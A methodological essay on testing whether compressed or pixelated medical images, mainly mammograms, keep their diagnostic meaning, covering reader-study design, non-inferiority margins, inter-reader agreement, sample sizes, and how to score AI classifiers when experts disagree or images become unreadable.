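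One model, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question. No damage to the image could change its answers, so a test of stability alone would rank it as perfectly robust. On a separate set of 80 X-rays, all with the finding present, it scored 100% while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. A comparison with experts therefore has to include healthy patients and check that the model uses the image. Lotfinia and colleagues checked image use by swapping in another patient's X-ray with the opposite finding. The three models that used the images changed only about half of their correct answers. The study did not include stronger commercial models.

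MedQ-Deg is much larger but doesn't fill the gap, because it reports no physicians' scores on its damaged images. Liu and colleagues write that physicians can usually still reach the correct diagnosis from imperfect images. One result does suggest that models often fail on images that still contain the evidence they need. Across all 40 models, accuracy fell most for recognising anatomy, by 4.5 points. Organs are mostly large, and radiologists had judged the diagnostic features still usable, so the evidence probably remained in most of these images.

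### A direct test with JPEG and pixelation

Researchers could settle this question for mammography by adding pixelated mammograms to the compressed ones in the classifier experiment proposed at the end of the previous section, and having radiologists read the same images as the networks. The table gives the most likely explanation when the original network misses cancers in damaged images that it found in the originals.

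| Radiologists | Retrained network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Find them | Finds them | Distribution shift |
| Find them | Misses them | A weakness in the network or its training |
| Miss them | Finds them | Evidence that people can't use, or a cue unrelated to the lesion |
| Miss them | Misses them | Information loss |

To distinguish the two explanations in the third row, the researchers could repeat the earlier check by covering where the specks were, then compare the result with that of covering an equal area elsewhere.

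The study would also need many more cancers than Makino and colleagues had. To measure a detection rate of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, it would need about 320 readings of different cancers at each level, for each type of lesion. Four or five well-chosen levels would therefore be more informative than nine with few readings each.

A program that imitates human readers, called a model observer, could reduce the cost. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) trained one to judge the resolution of MRI scans. Its share of correct answers was within 10 percentage points of human observers' across the reconstruction methods and scan speeds tested. That margin is too wide to reveal a 5-point drop in cancer detection. The program is also a neural network, so it might share the weaknesses of the classifiers under test. It could help choose which levels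 of JPEG and pixelation to study, but radiologists would still have to read the images at those levels.

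## How to test whether an image has kept its clinical meaning

The most direct way to test whether a damaged image still supports a diagnosis is to have clinicians make the diagnosis from it. Asking them to rate the image's quality is quicker but can mislead, because radiologists can give higher ratings to images on which they miss more tumours. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which three radiologists searched CT scans for cancer that had spread to the liver. Scans made with less radiation and AI reconstruction got a higher average quality rating than standard scans, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5, but the radiologists found only 136 of 161 tumours on them, compared with 159 on the standard scans. The experiment didn't test compression, and it can't separate the effect of the AI from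 that of the lower dose.

Delfino and colleagues work at the FDA but give their own views. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives the agency's official, nonbinding advice on reader studies of software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist. Comparing radiologists' readings with and without such software raises many of the same problems as comparing their readings of compressed and uncompressed images, so most of the advice also applies to compression studies.

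### The task, the finding and the image path

An evaluator should start by writing down one clinical decision and the smallest finding that could change it. In breast screening, the decision is whether to recall a woman for further tests, and the smallest finding might be a cluster of five calcium specks, each 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide. The evaluator needs to name the finding because an image may still be diagnostic for one finding but not for another.

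The corruption settings should come from the files that clinicians or the model receive. A JPEG file contains the quantisation tables that the encoder used, so software can read the coarseness of the rounding, along with the image dimensions, from a few hundred received files. The tables describe only the last round of compression. To detect earlier damage, the evaluator can send a test image with known specks through the whole route, including archiving, export, messaging and resizing, and compare the result with the original.

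Four settings are enough for most purposes:

1. no corruption
2. the typical setting on the route
3. a bad but realistic setting, which only 1 file in 20 exceeds
4. a setting so destructive that the specks certainly vanish

The destructive setting shows whether the test can detect the loss of specks. If radiologists recall the same women after the specks have gone, they are relying on something else, and a good result at the milder settings is not evidence that the specks survived. Software should also shift each image by a random 0 to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically before JPEG compression, because the position of the block grid can determine whether a speck survives.

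### Cases with known outcomes

Every case needs an outcome label from a biopsy or follow-up, because radiologists' readings alone can't show when every reader has missed the same cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared screening software with human readers and judged both against outcomes over 39 months. If clinicians have to decide any of the labels, the FDA advises against using those clinicians as readers in the study.

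The test set needs images of benign calcium specks as well as malignant ones. Compression may leave the specks visible but hide the shapes that distinguish cancer from harmless calcium, and a test with only cancers and healthy breasts would miss that loss.

A separate panel should confirm that each cancer is visible on the original, since compression can't hide a cancer that was already invisible. The panel should decide this without seeing the compressed versions, or it might favour cases that survive compression well or badly. FDA similarly advises developers not to add test cases based on how their software performed on them.

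A random sample would include too few cancers that are visible only as tiny specks, so the evaluator has to oversample them. FDA calls a study with extra difficult cases a stress test and encourages it, but warns that it biases the averages. Suppose compression lowers detection of these cancers by 10 percentage points and affects nothing else. The average loss would be 8 points if they make up 80% of the cancers in the study, but only 2 points in a clinic where they make up 20%. The study should therefore report results for these cancers separately and reweight the average to match the clinic's mix of cases.

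Oversampling cancers may also change how radiologists read the images. If they notice that half the women have cancer, they may recall women for more tests more readily than they would at work, so they should not know the proportion in advance. This bias probably affects absolute detection rates more than the difference between original and compressed images, because the proportion with cancer is the same for both.

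### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that compression makes no difference. A small study will often find no evidence against this simply because it has too few cases. In non-inferiority testing, the null hypothesis is that compression does unacceptable harm, so the data must rule out that harm before compression can be called acceptable.

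Let M be the largest acceptable fall in sensitivity. The two hypotheses are

H₀: sensitivity on originals − sensitivity on corrupted images ≥ M

H₁: sensitivity on originals − sensitivity on corrupted images < M

The corrupted images pass if the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is below the margin M. The invented results below use a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Measured loss | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
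|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −0.5 to 4.5 | Acceptable |
| 2 points | −5 to 9 | Not settled |
| 3.5 points | 2.2 to 4.8 | A real loss, but acceptable |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | Unacceptable |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either of the first two rows, but only the first row rules out a loss of 5 points. The Canadian study of thin-slice CT measured a loss of 10 points on JPEG images, so it couldn't have passed with any margin of 10 points or less.

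Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because it is easy to justify the observed loss afterwards. The study of breast-screening software set its margin at 5 points. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* used 10 points because its researchers considered a larger fall in sensitivity unacceptable. For compression, 10 points looks too generous, since it would allow a hospital to miss one more cancer in every ten to save storage. It helps to convert the margin into a number of missed cancers. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, a loss of 5 points means 3 more missed cancers per 10,000 women screened.

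Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists don't recall, needs its own margin. Without one, blurred images could pass the test even if radiologists maintained their sensitivity only by recalling almost everybody.

### Who reads what, and when

FDA recommends a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several clinicians read the same set of cases under each condition being compared. In the fully crossed version, every reader reads every case under every condition, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. With four settings and a repeat reading of the originals, each radiologist would read each mammogram five times.

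A study needs fewer readings if each radiologist reads every mammogram only twice, once as the original and once at a setting that depends on the radiologist and the case. The table shows an arrangement for eight radiologists and four equal groups of cases.

| Case group | Readers 1 and 5 | Readers 2 and 6 | Readers 3 and 7 | Readers 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Typical | Bad | Destructive |
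| B | Typical | Bad | Destructive | None |
| C | Bad | Destructive | None | Typical |
| D | Destructive | None | Typical | Bad |

Each setting appears once in every row and column, an arrangement called a Latin square, so no reader gets all the hard cases at one setting. Cases should go into the groups at random, with the same mix of findings in each. "None" means that the reader sees the original a second time.

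In each group, radiologists should see half the cases first as the original and half first at the assigned setting. If the original always came first, they might remember where the specks were, and if it always came second, they might do better on it just from practice. Each session should mix all the settings and include healthy breasts at each, so that radiologists can't use blockiness as a clue to cancer.

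FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same case, but *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) found a median gap of 14 days in 68 experiments that were open to memory bias. It cites research in which a gap of 50 days eliminated conscious memory of the images. About seven weeks is therefore safer than four, particularly for unusual-looking mammograms. Makino and colleagues avoided memory bias by showing each reader each image only once, at a random strength, but they could not then compare a reader's answers on two versions of the same image.

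The radiologists should work on their usual monitors and be free to zoom and change the window. They also need to practise using the numerical confidence scale on separate cases, because few of them use one at work.

### What to ask the readers

For each breast, the radiologist first decides whether to recall the woman, then marks the suspicious area and rates the chance of cancer from 0 to 100. FDA prefers an explicit decision to one that researchers infer from a rating, and suggests collecting both a decision and a rating. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both and used the ratings to calculate AUROC and the recall decisions to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

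The mark matters because a radiologist may correctly recall a woman with cancer even when the image has lost the evidence of it. For example, compression may have erased the specks, and the radiologist may have recalled her because of a harmless shadow elsewhere. The ratings can show damage before it changes any decisions. If every radiologist still recalls a woman but the average rating has fallen from 90 to 55, slightly more damage might change the decision.

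Readers also need a way to say that they can't tell. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes uninterpretable results, for example from poor image quality, from valid results that lie between positive and negative. A radiologist may be undecided because the blocks hide the breast tissue, or because the specks are clear but borderline in shape. The form should list these as separate answers, because compression is a likely cause only of the first. In *Feasibility of AI-Denoised Ultra-Low-Dose CT*, a pilot study of fracture detection, four radiologists similarly gave a diagnosis, their confidence in it, and separate judgements of image quality and whether the image was sufficient for diagnosis.

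Leaving out the "cannot tell" answers can make a damaged image look better than the original. Suppose a radiologist reads images from 50 women with cancer. On the originals she recalls 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. On the compressed images she recalls 30, dismisses 2 and can't tell for 18. If the researchers drop those 18, her sensitivity on the compressed images is 30 out of 32, or 94%.

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend reporting positive, negative and indeterminate results separately and counting indeterminate results as errors when calculating accuracy, a rule they call "intention to diagnose". Under this rule, the radiologist's sensitivity falls to 60%. They cite a meta-analysis of heart CT in which this approach gave an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other ways of handling unreadable results.

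Counting "cannot tell" as an error is a sensible default when a study tests whether the image supports the diagnosis. But it scores a radiologist who asks for a better copy the same as one who fails to recall a woman with cancer. One remedy is to ask radiologists who answer "cannot tell" whether they would recall the woman if no better image were available. The study can then report results with and without the option to request another file. It should also report uncertain answers separately from confident wrong ones, since uncertain answers suggest that the image has lost its meaning and confident wrong ones suggest that the meaning has reversed.

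### Reading the originals twice

Radiologists sometimes interpret the same image differently when they read it again. Unless the radiologists read the originals twice, researchers would attribute all of those changes to compression.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 cancers twice as originals and changes 6 decisions, 3 from recall to no recall and 3 the other way. She then reads another 100 similar cancers, once as originals and once compressed, and changes 10 decisions, 8 from recall to no recall and 2 the other way. Ordinary inconsistency could account for about 6 of these 10 changes, but it doesn't explain why 8 of them went in the same direction. Her sensitivity has fallen by 6 percentage points (8 minus 2), and this is the figure to compare with the margin.

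The repeat reading should come after the same gap and under the same conditions as the other readings. It also shows whether readers grew tired or more cautious between the first and last sessions.

### Readers and cases are both samples

A hospital wants to know how compression will affect its future patients and the radiologists who will read their images, not only those in the study. The confidence interval must therefore account for how much the result could vary with other readers or cases. Statisticians call this treating readers and cases as random effects.

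If every one of R readers reads every one of C cancers in both versions, the variance of the measured loss is approximately

Var = σ_R²/R + σ_C²/C + σ_E²/(R·C)

Here σ_R measures how much the loss differs between readers, σ_C how much it differs between cases, and σ_E the remaining variation in single readings. Suppose these are 4, 20 and 30 percentage points, with five readers and 100 cancers. The variance is 16/5 + 400/100 + 900/500 = 9, so the standard error is 3 points and the 95% margin of error is about 6.

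A researcher who treated the 500 pairs of readings as independent would calculate a variance of (16 + 400 + 900)/500 = 2.6 and a margin of error of only 3.2 points. The study can't exclude a loss of almost 7 points, but with this calculation a measured loss of 1 point would seem to pass a 5-point margin. With these five readers, adding more cancers could not bring the margin of error below 3.5 points.

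A study's conclusions can depend on whether the analysis treats readers as fixed or as a random sample. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* had five readers rate image quality and analysed the ratings both ways. When readers counted as a random sample, the confidence intervals were wider and some differences were no longer statistically significant. The researchers preferred to treat the readers as fixed because there were so few of them. That is defensible, but the result then applies only to those five people. A safety evaluation would do better to recruit more readers, from several hospitals and with different levels of experience.

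For the more complicated calculations, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes a program that works out the sample size for several study designs from estimates of these kinds of variation. A pilot study can supply the estimates.

### Agreement between readers

Sensitivity and specificity compare readers with the outcome. It is also useful to know whether readers still agree with each other, because growing disagreement is a sign that the image has become ambiguous. The usual measure for two readers is Cohen's kappa:

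κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two radiologists read 100 original images. Both call 40 positive and 50 negative, and they disagree on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those positive. They agree on 90%, so p_o is 0.90. Each calls 45 images positive and 55 negative in total, so p_e is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80.

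On corrupted versions of the same images, both call 25 positive and 45 negative. They disagree on the other 30, and each calls 15 of those positive. p_o is then 0.70, each calls 40 images positive in total, and p_e is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52. Kappa falls to 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. With 100 images, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.68 to 0.92 for the originals and 0.19 to 0.56 for the corrupted versions, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

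Fleiss' kappa is the usual version for more than two readers, and *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* used it for a group of radiotherapists. It has the same form, but p_o becomes the average share of reader pairs that agree. If four of five radiologists call an image positive, 6 of the 10 pairs agree. The skin-toxicity study also gives a common set of labels for kappa values, on which 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.38 is "fair".

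Such labels make poor pass marks, because some findings are hard to agree on in any image. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label 650 ordinary chest X-rays without the patients' histories. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "negative" and "positive" more than one between "negative" and "uncertain". Kappa was 0.67 for fluid around the lung but only 0.15 for partial lung collapse. A kappa of 0.15 on compressed X-rays would therefore be alarming for fluid but no evidence of harm for partial collapse.

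### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Agreement can also rise because the lesion has disappeared. Suppose 45 of the 100 patients in the example have biopsy-proven cancer, and the researchers compress the images much more heavily.

| Images | Both say positive | Both say negative | Split | Kappa | Positive calls per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 45 |
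| Corrupted | 25 | 45 | 30 | 0.38 | 40 |
| Heavily corrupted | 5 | 93 | 2 | 0.82 | 6 |

The radiologists agree with each other slightly more on the heavily corrupted images than on the originals, but each calls only 6 images positive and so misses at least 39 of the 45 cancers. Measuring agreement alone would wrongly suggest that heavy compression had restored the images' meaning.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that agreement between raters is often called reliability, and agreement with a gold standard is often called validity. Readings of the heavily corrupted images have high reliability but very poor validity. Checking each reader's answers against the biopsy results reveals the poor validity.

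Kappa also becomes erratic when nearly every answer is the same. If both radiologists call 96 images negative and disagree on the other 4, with each calling 2 of them positive, they agree on 96% of the images but kappa is −0.02. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes this as a paradox that affects all measures of this type. If both call every image negative, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The study should report the raw counts beside every kappa.

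### How many cases

The rule of three estimates roughly how many cases a test needs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An upper limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 cases with no failures, the figure given earlier. One changed reading among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

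Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and adds that whether a study finds harm also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

The 300 images must come from different patients. Five radiologists reading 60 mammograms also produce 300 readings, but if compression happens to preserve the specks in those 60 mammograms, all five will see them. Only the 60 cases are independent, so the upper limit is 5%.

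Even if compression is harmless, radiologists are also unlikely to give 300 unchanged readings. A radiologist who changes 5% of her decisions when she rereads identical originals would change about 15 of the 300. The rule works better for an event that ordinary inconsistency rarely causes, such as most of a panel recalling a woman based on the original image but not the compressed version.

When individual readings do change, a non-inferiority calculation is more suitable. If compression does no real harm, the number of cancers needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

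n = 6.2 × q / M²

where q is the share of cancers on which a reader's decision differs between the two versions, in either direction. The factor of 6.2 corresponds to a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The contrast-enhanced mammography study needed 112 cancers for its 10-point margin at 90% sensitivity. The formula gives the same number when q is 0.18, which is what two unrelated readings at that sensitivity would produce.

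Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of cancers needed, to about 445. Having the same radiologist read both versions reduces that number, because her decisions are usually consistent. If her two decisions differ on 10% of the cancers (q = 0.10), a 5-point margin needs about 250. But if compression lowers sensitivity by 2 points, only 3 points of the margin remain and the study needs almost 700 cancers. These figures ignore differences between readers, so a real study needs somewhat more.

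The study can also pass on average while some individual images fail. In the plan with eight readers, only two see each mammogram at each corrupted setting, which is too few to judge that image. Evaluators who need to judge each image have to show the same corrupted file to more readers.

### SSIM and PSNR as substitutes

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so developers will look for something cheaper. The obvious candidates are the similarity scores that software already calculates.

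Fytas and colleagues compared such scores with clinicians' judgements. They altered 323 chest X-rays to produce 1,571 versions and had five radiologists and radiographers rate how usable each was for diagnosis. They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 means that the score ranked the images in the same order as the clinicians. The correlation was 0.52 for PSNR, 0.78 for SSIM and 0.87 for HaarPSI, a score based on wavelets, which did best.

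The strong correlation of 0.87 was for images altered by changing settings such as contrast and sharpness, not by JPEG compression or pixelation. The clinicians also rated usability rather than making diagnoses, and in Jensen's experiment, ratings and detection moved in opposite directions.

Similarity scores are weakest on small, local damage. In *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025) altered an MRI scan in five ways, including compressing it as a JPEG and cutting a hole in it. All five versions had the same PSNR, and SSIM did not reflect how serious the hole was. They constructed the example to make this point, but the scores also have a mixed record on real tasks. According to *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024), SSIM agreed with radiologists in one competition to reconstruct MRI scans,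 but elsewhere it failed to detect false detail added by reconstruction programs. *M3-Score* (2026) cites evidence that both PSNR and SSIM underestimate blurring, the main damage from JPEG 2000.

None of this shows that either score tracks how accurately clinicians diagnose from compressed images. But if radiologists have approved a compression setting in a reader study, a hospital could then use a score such as SSIM to flag files that differ from their originals more than the tested ones did.

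### Mathematical model observers

A model observer is a program that performs a defined detection task, so it measures something closer to diagnosis than a similarity score does. Breger and colleagues trace the approach to work by Barrett and note that researchers must specify the task, the observer and the set of images.

The simplest kind multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "speck present". If the noise follows a normal distribution and is the same with and without the speck, the best possible weights give a detectability of

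d′ = √(sᵀK⁻¹s)

where s is the pattern that the speck adds to the image and K describes how the noise varies and how neighbouring pixels vary together. The observer's AUROC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the lone speck from the earlier example, 64 grey levels above its background, is in an image where each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Then d′ is 64/20 = 3.2 and AUROC is 0.99. Pixelation with 4×4 squares reduces the speck's contrast to 4 levels. It also averages the noise over 16 pixels, which lowers the standard deviation to 5, so d′ falls to 4/5 = 0.8 and AUROC to 0.71. An AUROC of 0.71 is the upper limit for any reader or program, even one that knows which square to examine, and a radiologist who has to search the whole breast will do worse.

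JPEG has no such simple formula because rounding affects each speck differently. Researchers can instead add thousands of simulated specks at random positions in real mammograms of healthy breasts, compress the images, and measure how often the observer finds the specks. This takes hours instead of months and can cover every Q from 1 to 100.

However, an ideal observer may use traces that no person can see. Researchers can make the program perform more like a person by limiting the detail it uses and adding random errors, but they must then tune it against real readers. There is little evidence that the results of such programs match those of clinicians on compressed images, and the MRI observer described earlier was used to assess resolution rather than disease. For now, model observers are best used to choose which settings radiologists should read and to rule out settings at which even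 an ideal observer fails.

### AI readers

A diagnostic AI model could also replace the radiologists in these tests. Developers can test such a model against human readers and patient outcomes, as the breast-screening software study did with its 5-point margin. But that study used ordinary screening mammograms, and a model that matches radiologists on those may not match them on damaged images, as Makino and colleagues found for soft-tissue lesions.

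An AI reader's success is more informative than its failure. If it marks the exact location of the specks in a compressed mammogram, and doesn't mark similar places in healthy breasts, the file still contains evidence of the specks, although a radiologist might not be able to see them. If the AI reader misses the specks, compression may have removed the evidence, or the image may differ too much from those the AI was trained on (distribution shift).

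Using an AI reader to judge the images can also make the reasoning circular when the system under evaluation is an AI model. If both models learned from similar data, they may fail on the same compressed images for the same reason. The evaluator would then blame lost clinical meaning for errors that a radiologist would have traced to the system. An AI reader should therefore first pass the same reader study as the people it replaces, with the same compression settings and small findings.

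## How to score a model when experts no longer agree

If a reader study shows that radiologists no longer agree on a mammogram's diagnosis after JPEG compression, scoring a classifier against the original diagnosis may penalize it for missing evidence that the compression removed. Dropping the image would hide how the classifier behaves on the compressed files that hospitals receive.

### Whose answer changed

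It helps to sort the images by whether the experts' answers changed and whether the model's did. Experts count as stable if their conclusions change no more between the original and the corrupted image than between two readings of the original. Experts who all switch from "cancer" to "normal" are not stable, even though they agree with each other.

| | Model's answer stays the same | Model's answer changes |
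|---|---|---|
| **Experts stable** | The model coped with the corruption, provided its answer was right to begin with | Model error, because the evidence was still there |
| **Experts not stable** | Possible hidden failure, especially if the model is still confident | Possibly a reasonable response to lost evidence, if the model also became less confident |

Suppose a model's answer changes on 20 of 200 images, a flip rate of 10%. If the experts' readings stayed the same on 10 of those 20, only those 10 changes clearly count against the model. Even a change from wrong to right counts, because it shows that the model is fragile. Suppose the model also gave the same confident answer as before on 30 images that the experts could no longer read. The flip rate doesn't include those 30, which may be the most dangerous cases in the test.

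A model that gives the same answer after an image becomes unreadable may have found a real signal that people can't see, so the unchanged answer shouldn't automatically count as a failure. Outcome labels can show whether the signal is real, but only over many images, since a single correct answer may be a guess. Suppose experts can't read 100 mammograms, 50 of them from women with cancer. A model that reports cancer in 35 of the women with cancer and 15 of those without is using some evidence, while a model that reports it in 35 of each group is not. Covering the lesion, as in the earlier check, would show whether the first model was relying on it.

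When a model's answer does change on an unreadable image, its stated probability matters more than its label. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, pixelation lowered the correct estimate of cancer risk for a woman with a fine line of calcium from 69% to 18%. A model whose estimate falls to 18% has therefore responded correctly, even if she has cancer, while one whose estimate falls to 1% has wrongly treated the lost detail as a sign that she is healthy.

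### Leaving the doubtful images out

The simplest way to handle unreadable images is to exclude them. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) did this with SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. Of 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, the study kept the 318 (44%) that all three considered gradable. Problems with how the public release stores its labels then reduced the number to 78.

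Excluding illegible images is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model reads legible ones. But patients will keep sending illegible images, and the score doesn't cover them. Leaving them out will usually make a model look better than it is in practice, although other exclusions can have the opposite effect. In the skin study, the 78 cases kept were harder than the 240 dropped in the last step, because they had more possible diagnoses per case and dermatologists were less confident about them.

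An evaluator can at least show how much the excluded images could change the model's score. Suppose a test set has 300 cancers, experts exclude 60 as unreadable, and the model finds 216 of the other 240. Its sensitivity is 90% on the readable images, but over all 300 it could be from 72%, if the model misses all 60 excluded cancers, to 92%, if it finds them all.

### Keeping the original label

If the biopsy label is kept as the correct answer, the score measures how often the model is wrong about patients, but it also counts unavoidable errors against the model. Accuracy also gives a lucky guess full credit and a justified "I can't tell" none.

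Scoring the model's stated probability reduces this second problem. A common measure is the squared error, also called the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. If a share p of the patients with a given appearance have cancer and the model states a probability q for each of them, its expected error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains in the image, which no model can remove. The second is zero when the model predicts the true share. In the example of 1,000 patients, 440 had either a fine line or a clump of calcium. On the original images, the lowest possible error for these patients was 0.085. Pixelation turned both shapes into the same pale square, which raised the minimum to 0.149. A model that scores 0.149 on the pixelated images is doing as well as possible, while one that still predicts 69% for every pale square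 scores 0.41.

The minimum error is known here only because the example is invented. In a real study, the evaluator sees only the total error and needs expert readings or a retrained model to estimate how much of it was unavoidable.

### Using the spread of expert opinions

Many findings have no biopsy or follow-up, so the only labels are expert readings. When the experts disagree, evaluators can score the model against each expert's reading and average the results. Evaluators often use a majority vote instead, but that treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous reading.

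Suppose three of five experts say that an image shows cancer and two say that it doesn't. A model that states a 95% chance of cancer has an expected error of

0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.36

and a model that states 60% has an expected error of

0.6 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.24

The model that states 60% rightly scores better because it matches the experts' uncertainty. Under a majority vote, the label would be "cancer" and the confident model would score better, with an error of 0.0025 against 0.16 for the cautious one. If compression had caused the experts' disagreement, majority voting would favor the model that didn't reflect it.

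Scoring a model against the spread of expert votes can also mislead. With only five experts, a 3–2 split is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of all experts saying "cancer". The share of experts who say yes can also differ from the chance of disease. All five radiologists might recall a woman for more tests when her chance of cancer is 5%, because the usual threshold for a breast biopsy is about 2%. Averaging the experts' stated probabilities avoids this problem better than counting their votes.

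The bias is most serious when all the experts are wrong. If compression hides a cancer and all five radiologists report a normal breast, a model that assigns a 0% probability of cancer gets a perfect score. A model that correctly assigns 90%, based on traces too faint for people to see, gets a squared error of 0.81.

Experts can agree on a wrong diagnosis even when images are not compressed. On the difficult skin images in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, dermatologists agreed with each other (kappa 0.275) more than they agreed with the labels (kappa 0.08, close to chance).

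For compressed images with biopsy results, the best main score is the squared error between the model's prediction and the biopsy result, calculated over all images and also reported separately for those that experts could still read. If no outcome is available, the spread of expert opinions is a reasonable substitute. When there is an outcome, the spread also helps determine which of the model's errors were avoidable.

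### Stutz and colleagues on skin conditions

The most thorough work on scoring medical models against disagreeing experts comes from dermatology. *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions from three consumer-camera photographs. For each case, several dermatologists each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

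The standard method gives a condition 1 point for first place on a dermatologist's list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The condition with the highest total is taken as the correct answer. Stutz and colleagues instead treat the experts' combined opinion as uncertain. They use a statistical model to draw many sets of probabilities that are consistent with the lists, find the most likely condition in each set, and check whether the classifier's answer includes it. The "uncertainty-adjusted accuracy" is the fraction of times it does, averaged over all sets and cases.

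One version of their method, applied to the 3–2 split, draws the probability of cancer from a Dirichlet distribution, which for two possible answers is a curve between 0 and 1, centred here on 0.6. The evaluator chooses how tightly the curve clusters, based on how much they trust the experts. If the five votes count as five observations, cancer is the more likely answer in 69% of draws, so a classifier that answers "cancer" gets 0.69 of a point instead of 1. If the evaluator trusts the experts ten times as much, the classifier gets about 0.92.

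In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The points system ranks hemangioma first. Two classifiers each listed three possible diagnoses. Both lists included hemangioma, so both classifiers would count as correct, but only one list also included melanoma. Under the new method, the classifier that left out melanoma scored 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the statistical model, while the other scored 1 or 0.99.

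At least a quarter of the cases had significant uncertainty about the top diagnosis. With trust in the experts set at a medium level, a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws of the labels. A 2-point improvement on such a test set may therefore reflect only a favourable choice of labels. When Stutz and colleagues required a classifier's top two or three diagnoses to match the experts', scores fell sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

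In an informal discussion of the most uncertain cases, two dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to labelling mistakes. This matters for compressed images because more experts or better training can reduce mistakes but can't restore information that the image doesn't contain.

The study didn't test compression or pixelation, and it had no outcome labels to check whether the experts' combined opinion was right. Another weakness is that the method requires choosing a level of trust. Stutz and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of levels, which is honest but makes it harder to set a pass mark.

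Majority-vote labels can also cause errors when a model reports a set of possible diagnoses. Developers can tune such sets to include the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95%. According to *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), tuning them on majority-vote labels produces overconfident sets that too often leave out critical conditions.

### Refusing to answer

A model's safest response to an unreadable image is often to decline to answer. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, notes that models can give results that look reliable on low-quality images and recommends that models refer uncertain cases to an expert. Declining might also prompt the hospital to send the original file, which could solve the problem within minutes.

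When a model can refuse to answer, its coverage (the share of images it answers) trades off against its error rate on those images. The table gives invented results for a model that would make 100 errors if it answered all 1,000 images.

| Images refused | Errors avoided | Coverage | Error rate on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 40 | 90% | 6.7% |
| 300 | 75 | 70% | 3.6% |

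The first 100 refusals avoid 40 errors, but the next 200 avoid only 35 more. Refusing at random would leave the error rate at 10%, so a lower rate shows that the model is more likely to refuse images it would get wrong. But a model can achieve a low error rate by refusing everything except the easiest images, so evaluators should also report what share of the cancers it refused. If the 300 refused images include most of the small cancers, the model has avoided the cases where the hospital needed help.

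To combine errors and refusals in one score, the evaluator has to set a penalty for each. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and a refusal loses c points, a model should refuse when its chance of being wrong exceeds c. For the image with the 3–2 split, answering "cancer" has a 40% chance of being wrong, if the experts' split is a good guide. The model should therefore refuse if a refusal loses 0.2 points, but answer if it loses 0.5. Missing a cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, so the two errors need separate penalties.

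A model's own confidence is an unreliable basis for rejecting damaged images. MedQ-Deg found a calibration shift in which answers stayed largely consistent as accuracy fell. Many systems therefore use a separate program, called a quality gate, to reject bad images before they reach the classifier.

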